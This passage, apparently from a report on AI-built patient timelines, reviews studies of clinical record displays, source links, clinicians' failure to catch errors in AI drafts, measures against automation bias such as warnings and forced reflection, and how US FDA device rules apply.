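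Plaisant helped develop LifeLines, a program that fits an overview of a patient's record on one screen (Plaisant, Mushlin and colleagues, *LifeLines*, 1998). Dots and horizontal lines represent problems, diagnoses, test results and medicines, and users can zoom in for detail.

Alonso, Rose and colleagues (1998), in *Viewing personal history records*, asked 36 people to answer questions about personal histories using either a fixed LifeLines picture or a table. The LifeLines group answered much faster overall, mainly on questions that involved comparing periods of time or connecting different categories of event. They also remembered more afterwards. The picture was weaker on precise dates and overlapping events. A later prototype addressed this by showing the full date in a pop-up box and keeping a text list at the bottom of the screen.

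In a test of first impressions, LifeLines reduced some of the biases that the table produced. This is the most relevant result for automation bias, and it suggests that layout can affect judgement as well as speed. But the work was partly for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice, the prototype displayed young people's legal and placement histories, and participants did not have to make a diagnosis.

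HARVEST, a later system, used language software to extract problems from doctors' notes. It displayed them as a word cloud above a timeline, with links to the notes that mentioned them. In *HARVEST, a longitudinal patient record summarizer*, Hirsch, Tanenbaum and colleagues (2014) gave physicians timed tasks with HARVEST or with their hospital's usual system. The physicians liked HARVEST very much, but their speed and performance were about the same with either system. They had never used HARVEST before, so matching a familiar system was a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the timeline helped.

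A narrower task provides better evidence of a time saving. In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation*, reviewers decided whether patients really had a particular disease. They took an average of 30 minutes to review 20 patients using an organised profile of each patient's coded data, and 67 minutes using the full charts. Accuracy was similar. For type 1 diabetes, it was 87.5% with the profiles and 85.0% with the charts. But the reviewers knew which disease they were looking for, and the invented patient's doctor doesn't.

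In *ClinicalPath*, Linhares, Lima and colleagues (2022) tested a display closer to the track layout. It has a row for each test and a column for each day. Coloured arrows show whether a result is above or below the normal range, and by how much. Fifteen Brazilian medical graduates used it to review a patient with almost 10,000 results. All fifteen correctly answered three simple questions about the display. Four harder questions asked whether they agreed with a proposed diagnosis, and 50 of their 60 answers were correct.

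The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ClinicalPath is better than an ordinary list of results. When an open question asked what else they had noticed, only six of the 15 participants reported a further finding, and only four mentioned raised blood glucose that pointed to diabetes. Some may have seen it without writing it down. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that doctors will notice whatever is on the screen.

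Twelve of the 15 participants named the colours and arrows as the most useful feature. These would not pick out the invented patient's June weight, so the software would have to plot the change instead. Participants also complained that the names and dates disappeared when they zoomed in and scrolled. This matters because a timeline's main use is to show a doctor the date of each result.

### How source links work

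The simplest source link opens the whole document an entry came from. It is easy to build, but the doctor then has to find the right line in a letter that may run to several pages. A link to the exact sentence takes more work:

1. Before the LLM reads a note, an ordinary program numbers its sentences.
2. The LLM returns each event with the numbers of the sentences that support it.
3. The program confirms that those sentences exist and that any figure in the entry also appears in them.
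4. When the doctor points at the entry, the sentence appears in a small window. A click opens the full note at that place.

The window should also show the surrounding words. If the diabetes clinic's letter says "sister has type 2 diabetes" and the software shows only "type 2 diabetes", the link would appear to support a diagnosis in the patient.

The link for a laboratory result or a measured weight can go to the row in the hospital's database that holds the value, unit and time. Many events have no such row, including about a third of those Kumar and colleagues examined, so the links for these events can only go to a sentence.

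Some entries need more than one link. "7 kg less than on 12 January" depends on two weights, so the doctor needs a link to each. An event and its time may also come from different places, such as a note and a medication table. If the entry links only to the note, the doctor won't find the time shown on the timeline and might reject a correct entry or, worse, stop trusting the links.

Even a perfect link shows only that the record contains the statement. The link beside "likely mechanical back pain" will open the physiotherapist's note even if that opinion was wrong or a later note withdrew it. If the software missed the June weight, the doctor will have no entry to click.

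### Whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

Two studies suggest that clinicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts. Both concern text that doctors edit before it goes out under their name, which ought to encourage careful reading.

The first, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), reports a pilot at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The researchers compared two summaries of each of 100 admissions lasting four to eight days, one written by the patient's own doctors and the other drafted by a tool inside the hospital's record system, which is made by the company Epic.

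Ten trainee doctors edited both accounts without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each account. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, with two rating each pair.

| | AI draft | Doctors' version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of the text changed | 31.5% | 44.8% |
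| Average number of characters changed | 617 | 782 |

Small and colleagues take the lower share of editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. They may be partly right, since the senior doctors rated the edited AI versions as more complete. But the AI drafts were also longer, so the same amount of editing would be a smaller share of the text. The difference in the number of characters changed could be due to chance.

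The senior doctors also rated the edited AI versions slightly worse on made-up or wrong content. They saw no difference in 129 of 200 ratings, preferred the doctors' version in 52 and preferred the AI's in 19. In most of the 52, they rated the doctors' version only slightly better. So the trainees changed less of the AI text and left somewhat more errors in it, which is what automation bias would produce.

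Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes, along with the instructions they gave the model and the design of the study. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the AI drafts may have contained more to begin with, and three minutes is very little time to check a page of someone else's text.

Some of the errors put events in the wrong order, which would be a serious fault in a timeline. The researchers trace these errors to the tool's summarising process, which introduced wrong dates. The models of the time couldn't take in a whole admission, so the tool summarised each note, merged the note summaries into a summary for each day, and then summarised the differences between days. Newer models don't need this workaround. By 2025 Epic's tool was using GPT-4o, which could take in far more text at once, according to the Dutch evaluation *Assessing the quality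 of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*.

After the pilot, NYU Langone linked every fact in the AI's summaries to the original note. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), lead author William Small says clinicians need to know that AI output can be persuasive, and that busy people easily copy and paste without thinking about the consequences. The pilot can't show whether the links reduce errors, because the trainees in it didn't have them.

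In the other study, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and planted a factual error or a harmful omission in four of the replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

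This simulation shows that a doctor's approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct. It included only four errors and had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show whether AI drafts lead to worse messages overall. The omissions are especially relevant to a timeline, because a doctor who reads only the draft won't see that anything is missing.

Careful checking also uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the AI drafts reduced their workload.

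### A trial of summaries with references

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested a design closer to a timeline. Their software summarises the history of patients admitted with heart failure. It uses a fixed list of items, such as previous heart procedures, diuretic doses and "dry weight" (the patient's weight without excess fluid). An LLM extracts these items from recent notes, along with each note's type and date, and combines them into a summary with references at the bottom.

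Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients. They had only the record for half of the patients, and both the record and the summary for the other half.

| | Record only | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Practice had a larger effect than the summary, as the physicians averaged 12.50 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last. All eight still said they would probably use the summaries, and seven thought the summaries would save time.

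Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions finished faster. This doesn't prove the summary made them faster, because they chose when to rely on it and may have gone back to the record for patients whose histories were hardest to piece together.

When physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. The figure was about 83% for questions about heart procedures and dry weight, but only 27.6% for questions about reasons not to give ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm something a summary mentions than to trust that something it doesn't mention is absent from the record. If so, the physicians were right to check the record, because a summary can easily leave out an old drug reaction.

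That is encouraging for timelines, but the physicians were answering a question about the drug. Nobody will ask the invented patient's doctor whether a nurse at the blood pressure clinic recorded a weight. This software might well have missed the weight too, because it read only a few recent notes for each patient and left out measurements stored outside them.

The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to use them. They asked for sources that appear when the user points at a fact, and for the name of whoever wrote the original note.

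### The cost of checking 40 entries

Suppose a timeline has 40 entries and a doctor needs ten seconds to open each source, read the passage and return. Checking them all would take nearly seven minutes, about half of the median 13-minute visit in Penda's clinics without AI Consult. Checking VISTA Architect's 158 events would take 26 minutes, as long as reading the record often takes now. Few doctors will do this for every patient. DigiTeam's users opened an average of 2.9 links per patient, which would take about half a minute at this rate.

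The designer can make each check faster. If pointing at an entry immediately shows the source passage and each check takes three seconds, checking all 40 entries takes two minutes. Some doctors might do that for a worrying patient, but most will still check only a few entries, so it matters which ones they check.

One option is to check a random sample. Five entries take 50 seconds. If two of the 40 are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

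1 − (35 × 34) / (40 × 39) ≈ 24%

A doctor who checks five entries at random and finds them all correct has learned very little about the rest of that patient's timeline. Sampling is more useful to the hospital. If staff check five entries in each of 200 timelines and 4% are wrong, they will find about 40 errors, enough to estimate the overall error rate and see which kinds of entry are wrong most often.

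For an individual patient, the doctor does better to check the entries that would change the decision if they were wrong. For the invented patient, these are the two weights, the start of the weight loss, the HbA1c result and the date of the diet advice. Checking these five entries takes 50 seconds, the same as checking a random sample of five. It may not catch more faults, but those it catches could change the decision.

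The weakness of this method is that the doctor's first idea determines what gets checked. A doctor who already believes the patient has diabetes and a sore back will open the HbA1c result and the physiotherapist's note, find both correct and feel reassured. It helps to ask which entry is hardest to explain with the current diagnosis. In this case, it is the weight loss that began before the diet.

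Software can also check every entry before the doctor sees it. Some of these checks need no AI, since an ordinary program can confirm that "75 kg" appears in the linked sentence or that a result belongs to the right patient. It is harder to decide whether a sentence supports an entry, so designers usually use a second LLM for that.

Such a checker can raise a lot of false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues used one to review 52 summaries written from CliniCIRCA's timelines, it flagged 262 possible errors, and human reviewers upheld only 39. That is about five flags per summary, four of them wrong. Looking at five flags takes 50 seconds, far less than checking everything. The greater danger is that doctors will learn to ignore the flags, or will treat unflagged entries as verified.

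The checker did better on individual timeline entries, with an F1 score of about 67% for finding errors when measured against the human reviewers. If it missed as many errors as it raised false alarms, it would catch about two-thirds of them. Correcting those would reduce the average number of errors in a 40-entry timeline with a 4% error rate from 1.6 to about 0.5. That seems worth having, provided the screen doesn't mark the remaining entries with a reassuring green tick.

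A sensible arrangement would use all three methods, with software checking every entry, the doctor checking the few that the plan depends on, and the hospital checking a sample across patients. But all three start from the entries on the screen, so they won't find missing entries, which someone has to look for in the patient's record.

The links can make this easier. If clicking on any weight opened a list of every weight in the record, a doctor who checked the January figure would also see the June one, even if the timeline had left it out. This works only if the nurse entered the weight in a measurement field or the software can search the notes for weights. The screen could also show the date of the latest document the software received from each clinic. If the blood pressure clinic's line read "nothing received since last year", the doctor would know to ask about recent visits or just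 weigh the patient.

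## Adding checks against over-reliance

Quick source links make checking easier, but the doctor still has to see a reason to check. Designers have tried several ways to encourage checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most of them into those that help people judge how reliable the AI is and those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves. Most of the clinical experiments used AI diagnoses, so a measure that worked in them may do little for a timeline.

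### Warning signals

A warning signal marks the AI output that deserves the most doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested one in the later of their two trials, with 72 physicians who had already had training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone, while the other group also saw two cues:

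1. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
2. A number and a traffic light rated the recommendation for that particular case.

Qazi and colleagues specified the traffic light's rules when they registered the trial. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. An average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy gives a red light, 100% gives green, and anything else gives orange.

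The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians who never opened the panel saw neither cue, so the effect on those who read the advice may have been larger. The two cues always appeared together, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the traffic light added to the simple reminder.

The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. If the whole gain came from those three cases, it was about 15 points on each. With an AI that is wrong one time in ten, that would raise the average score by only 1.5 points. If the cues also made physicians doubt correct advice, there might be no gain at all. Suppose they cost 2 points on each case with correct advice. To produce the trial's result, the gain on each case with wrong advice must then have been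 17.2 points, and with an AI that is right 90% of the time the two effects cancel out:

0.1 × 17.2 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.08

The signal itself can also be wrong. It may cast doubt on good advice, which wastes time and may talk a clinician out of a correct diagnosis. Or it may leave bad advice unmarked, which is more dangerous because clinicians who look out for red may stop checking everything else. The trial's overall score doesn't separate these effects, but an invented example shows what they depend on. Suppose clinicians are right in 45% of cases when the AI is wrong and there is no signal. A red light raises that to 65%, and a green one lowers it to 30%. If the signal catches a share d of the AI's errors, it leaves clinicians no better or worse off on those cases when:

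65d + 30(1 − d) = 45

This gives d = 15/35, or about 43%. A signal that catches a smaller share of errors than that does more harm than good when the AI is wrong.

The trial may overstate how many errors such a signal would catch. GPT-5.1 was both the source of the advice and one of the three raters, but the researchers had planted the errors, so it was rating mistakes it hadn't made. In a clinic it would be rating its own mistakes, and it would probably miss more of them. The other two models may miss some of the same ones.

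Averaging can also hide disagreement between models. If two models are 100% confident and the third is 60% confident, the average is 87%. If the usual accuracy is 85%, the light would be orange despite the third model's low confidence. Showing the lowest rating as well would fix this, but it would also cause more alarms.

A signal makes sense for single entries on a timeline, such as a date that the software had to infer, but a light for the whole timeline is a bad idea. If the raters see only the timeline, they can't know that the invented patient's June weight is missing, and an incomplete history would get a green light. Giving them the full record might not help enough. The LLMs that Fox and colleagues tested caught only 25% to 37% of incomplete notes, which is below the break-even point in the example.

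The accuracy reminder suits a timeline better. A line such as "In the last audit, timelines left out 6 of every 100 relevant events" makes the doctor aware of omissions, which are the hardest fault to see. The hospital has to do the audit first, and a figure from the vendor's test data is a poor substitute.

### Explanations

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, highlighting parts of an X-ray to show the reasons for an AI's answer hardly reduced the harm from a biased model. LLMs can now explain their answers in fluent prose, but the evidence on whether this better helps clinicians reject bad answers is mixed.

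Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations on lay people and doctors. Nature Medicine published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people saw the AI's answer:

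| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped accuracy the most when the AI was right and hurt it the most when the AI was wrong. It made people follow the AI more without making them noticeably more selective. By the break-even formula, the AI has to be right more than 63% of the time to improve accuracy with the bare answer (14.6 / 23.2), and nearly the same, 61%, with the written explanation (21.1 / 34.5).

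In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which covered a much wider range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI suggestions raised this by 21.5 points overall, and wrong suggestions did almost no harm. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of harm to the doctors' expertise. That may be part of the reason, but the doctors' accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. The result therefore doesn't show that wrong suggestions would do little harm in a hospital whose doctors usually get the diagnosis right.

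Written explanations brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, but didn't improve accuracy more than the bare answer did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 points with the bare answer, though that difference could be due to chance.

The format of an explanation also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

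| Layout | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and the reasons for it were wrong.

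Spitzer and colleagues believe that the step-by-step argument helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with the argument as with a single diagnosis. They also followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with a faulty argument. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 making fewer mistakes when it reasoned in steps. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but its advantage was no longer clear in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every layout.

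The result for the ranked list is more striking, though it comes from a handful of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. A timeline with tidy tracks for symptoms, weight and blood tests could create the same illusion about the patient's history.

The doctor may want to know why an entry is in the timeline or where its date came from. A short note such as "February, from the nurse's note of 8 June" is enough. The software shouldn't add a paragraph connecting the entries, because an account of how the diet led to the weight loss would effectively be a diagnosis.

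### The doctor's opinion before the AI's

Doctors who commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that in radiology, AI findings influence clinicians more when the findings are shown first. Later results don't all favour having the doctor give an opinion first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 US physicians should see an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 before or after giving their own. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered first using ordinary resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answer. The software could also show both groups a table of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

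Physicians scored an average of 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% for answers given before seeing the AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

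That result may not count against making doctors commit first, because Everett and colleagues planted no errors and the AI scored close to 90% on its own. When an AI is that good, any arrangement that makes people follow it more will raise their scores. Even so, physicians in the group that answered first made their diagnosis and next steps worse in 12 cases after seeing the AI's analysis, and improved them in 52.

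Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's suggestions first, and their AI was wrong more often. Final accuracy was again about the same either way, but when a suggestion was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they had seen it first. Among doctors who got written explanations, the share the researchers classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestions first.

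That label is crude because it covers any doctor who was right only in cases where the AI was right. Each doctor saw two or three wrong suggestions, and a doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those cases wrong. Many independent but inaccurate doctors would therefore count as deferential. The comparison between the two orders is more informative than the share of doctors given the label, because the label is equally crude for both groups.

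Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. Delaying suggestions can protect doctors from wrong advice, but a doctor who has already settled on mechanical back pain may dismiss good suggestions along with bad ones.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's answers depended on what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time if it hadn't read them beforehand, and 48% of the time if it had, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. A second opinion from a model that has read the first is therefore not fully independent. The software should run the model before the doctor types anything, store the result, and compare it with the doctor's plan later.

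A plain timeline contains no AI opinion to withhold until the doctor has formed a view. It does show other clinicians' opinions, so the doctor reads "likely mechanical back pain" before making their own assessment. Hiding recorded diagnoses until the doctor commits to a view would be unsafe. Timing matters mainly for the warning about uninvestigated weight loss, which already appears only after the doctor has written a plan.

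### Forced reflection

Designers can also add steps that interrupt clinicians and prompt them to think. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is older than medical AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation and gives examples such as checklists, a pause before a diagnosis becomes final, and a requirement that the clinician name an alternative.

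Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known test of such checks with AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, forced reflection reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also make people perform worse.

There is little clinical evidence on these checks. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) proposes, but does not test, building forced reflection into AI for conditions such as sepsis, where it could prompt doctors to consider evidence against their first idea. The closest thing to a trial is Everett and colleagues' study, in which one group of physicians had to answer before seeing the AI and then keep or revise their answer. They took about a minute longer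 per case than the group that saw the AI first, but this difference could be due to chance. It was clearer, at about a minute and a half, without the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

Forced reflection suits a timeline better than the other measures do, because it can use questions about the entries and needs no AI diagnosis. After doctors have written a plan, the software could ask them to identify any entries their diagnosis doesn't explain, without giving its own verdict.

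If the question appears for every patient, doctors will soon type "none" without looking. Answering it would also take 50 minutes for every 100 patients, at 30 seconds each. Like opening source links, it won't reveal a missing entry.

### Training

Training is the measure that hospitals can introduce without changing the software. The trials suggest that a general course in AI isn't enough. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did much worse when the advice contained errors. In the later trial, physicians needed at least ten hours of training to enter, including practice in evaluating a model's output, and the warning cues still improved their scores. Neither trial had an untrained group, so it's unclear how much the training helped, if at all.

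Medical knowledge may protect clinicians more than knowledge about AI. Xu and colleagues also gave their harder task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Participants with more expertise in skin disease were also less likely to be deferential. This is partly due to how the researchers defined "deferential", since someone who knows more dermatology will get more of the AI's wrong cases right. If knowledge protects people, those who most need an AI's help are also the least able to notice its mistakes.

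For a timeline, a short exercise with the tool seems more promising than a long course. Doctors could read three or four invented records alongside timelines, some of which leave out an important entry, and then find out what they missed. A half-hour exercise for 20 doctors takes ten hours of working time, while a 20-hour course takes 400. Nobody has yet shown that such an exercise works, and its effect may fade after months without a visible error. The exercise would at least teach doctors which documents the software never receives.

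### Fatigue

All of these measures take effort, and clinicians can spare less of it late in a shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week emergency department study, published in Nature Medicine, that gives some idea of how quickly use can fall. The study tested SHAKED, a tool that combined several LLMs to give doctors suggestions. It included 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which had the tool.

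Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Poor quality doesn't seem to have been the reason, since reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Each extra hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

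Yesil blames exhaustion, which is plausible, but the department may also get busier as a shift goes on, and the fall over the four weeks may be partly due to the novelty wearing off. Doctors were more likely to use the tool when they were consulting radiology, so they hadn't simply given up on it. Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department whether or not their unit had the tool.

Even if doctors use a tool less, they may still rely too much on the advice they do read. The evidence on how tired or overloaded doctors treat that advice is contradictory. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under mental strain rejected more algorithmic advice. *MDEF-AI* cites a study in which AI recommendations swayed clinicians more under strain, even when the recommendations were poor. These findings could both be true if overloaded doctors ignore advice that creates work and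 accept advice that saves it. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists moved closer to the AI's estimates under a countdown, which is consistent with doctors accepting advice that saves work.

A clinician who takes a shortcut with a timeline will probably read it and skip the record. At the end of a long day, a doctor may trust the timeline to be complete and open none of its source links. That doctor will also skip any check that needs an extra click, just when it is most useful, so the essential checks should run automatically.

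Automatic checks can wear doctors out too. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts that they stop paying attention, among the reasons emergency and intensive care units make poor use of such tools. The warning about the invented patient's weight loss is likely to cause this. If the hospital shows it whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%, as many as 49 in 50 warnings could concern patients who have no cancer.

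The wording of warnings can give doctors less reason to start ignoring them. A warning that begins "Suspected pancreatic cancer" will usually turn out to be wrong. It could instead begin "Weight down 8.5% since January; the plan includes no investigation", which is correct whenever the software has the right weights and has read the plan correctly. The warning can then name pancreatic cancer as one reason to investigate.

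### A set of checks for the invented patient's clinic

The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Evidence | Cost | Fit with a timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | One trial with 72 physicians, always combined with a reminder: 7.6 points better | False alarms; false reassurance from green | Useful for doubtful entries, risky for the whole timeline |
| Accuracy reminder | Same trial, never tested alone | A regular audit | Good if it states how many events are missing |
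| Explanations | Mixed; fluent ones made lay people follow wrong answers more | Reading time | Limited to where an entry or date came from |
| Doctor's opinion first | No clear overall difference; some protection when the AI is wrong | About a minute per case; some good advice ignored | Good for a warning that follows the plan |
| Forced reflection | Less over-reliance, but hardly any clinical tests | Time and irritation | Good if doctors seldom see it |
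| Training | No trial with an untrained group | From half an hour to 20 hours per doctor | Good if doctors practise on incomplete timelines |

The invented patient's family doctor works in an ordinary practice, with short appointments and no urgent need to decide within minutes. A reasonable set for such a practice has five parts:

1. **A reminder above the timeline.** One line gives the share of events missing at the last audit and names any clinic whose documents the software hasn't received.
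2. **The doctor's plan first.** Before the appointment, the model reads the record and stores its concerns. The doctor sees none of them until the plan is on file.
3. **One warning, with one question.** If the plan leaves a serious concern uninvestigated, the screen shows the facts behind it and asks what explains them. The doctor can order a test or write a reason for not doing so.
4. **A half-hour exercise.** New users practise on timelines with missing entries before they use the tool with patients.
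5. **A fresh weight.** A nurse weighs every patient aged 60 or over who comes in with a new problem.

This set leaves out the traffic light for the whole timeline and written explanations that link the entries, because both could falsely reassure the doctor. It also leaves out a reflection question for every patient, which would take too much time. If the warning appears for three patients in every 100 and takes two minutes each, it adds six minutes, compared with 50 for the reflection question. Writing the plan first adds almost no time, since the doctor has to write one anyway.

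Suppose the timeline is complete and the doctor writes, "Continue diabetes tablets and back exercises." The warning then shows the two weights, the February start of the weight loss and the March diet advice, with a field for the doctor to explain the loss. A doctor who types "diet" can see on the same screen that the loss began before the advice. A tired doctor may still type it, so the practice should review a sample of these answers.

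If the software missed the June weight, the warning may never appear. The fresh weight covers this case because it comes from a scale in the practice, so it doesn't depend on which documents the software received or how well it read them. A reading of 75 kg next to January's 82 kg would show the loss even if every note from the blood pressure clinic were missing. If 20 patients in every 100 need weighing, this takes a nurse about 20 minutes.

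## Checking which medical device and liability rules apply

Adding a warning to a timeline can change the tool's legal status as well as the doctor's behaviour. In the United States and the European Union, software that only displays a patient's record is usually not a medical device, but software that interprets the record may be one. Whether the tool counts as a medical device largely determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine it before hospitals use it.

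The fictional patient's doctor follows English guidance, and Britain has its own device rules. But the vendor may also want to sell the tool in the US and the EU.

### The US test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, and a timeline might qualify under either of two exemptions.

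The FDA's *Step 4*, part of an online guide for developers, describes an exemption for software that stores, transfers or displays electronic patient records equivalent to a paper chart. Healthcare professionals must have created or reviewed the records, and the records must be part of a certified IT system. However, the FDA doesn't currently enforce device rules against software that lacks only the certification. The developer must not intend the software to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment.

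A program that sorts existing notes by date probably qualifies. It is harder to call a tool a display if an LLM decides which events matter and works out when the weight loss began. If the vendor advertises that tool as a help with diagnosis, it will probably need the other exemption, which covers decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

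1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
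4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Criterion 1 allows a timeline to quote a radiologist's report, but software that examines the scan is a device. Repeated measurements are less clear-cut. The FDA counts readings from a continuous glucose sensor and a series of blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours as patterns. Separate measurements at clinic visits generally don't count, so the software can calculate the change in the invented patient's weight between January and June.

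Source links help with Criterion 4. The FDA recommends that software identify the information it used, describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it, and alert the user to missing or unexpected data. In one FDA example, software that reads a patient's record and lists follow-up options after a mammogram is a device, partly because the doctor can't tell which information it considered or what most influenced the list. A cancer flag that didn't show the two weights behind it would have the same problem.

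The recommendation about missing data only partly deals with entries the software overlooks. If the software overlooked the nurse's note, it might display "No weight recorded after 12 January". That would be false, although it might prompt the doctor to weigh the patient.

### Four versions of the timeline

| What the tool shows | Likely position in the US |
|---|---|
| Plain timeline | Not a device, either as a record display or as decision support |
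| Timeline with flags, such as "weight down more than 5% in six months" | Not a device if the doctor can see the rule and the weights, and the decision isn't urgent |
| Timeline with a risk score for pancreatic cancer | Possibly a device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the score isn't urgent and the doctor can review its basis |
| Timeline with a single diagnosis | A device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if no other diagnosis is reasonable |

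The first two rows rely on analogy. The FDA's examples of acceptable functions include patient summaries, comparisons of a patient's data with guidelines, and flags for out-of-range results, but not a timeline built by an LLM. The agency has also treated some note-writing aids for clinicians as administrative software, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it is still unclear how far this treatment extends.

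A ranked list of diagnoses can meet Criterion 3, so the tool could rank possible causes of the weight loss and stay outside the device rules if it met the other criteria. Allowing a ranked list is an odd way to limit automation bias, because the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong diagnoses more often when they saw a ranked list than when they saw only one diagnosis, though in just a handful of cases.

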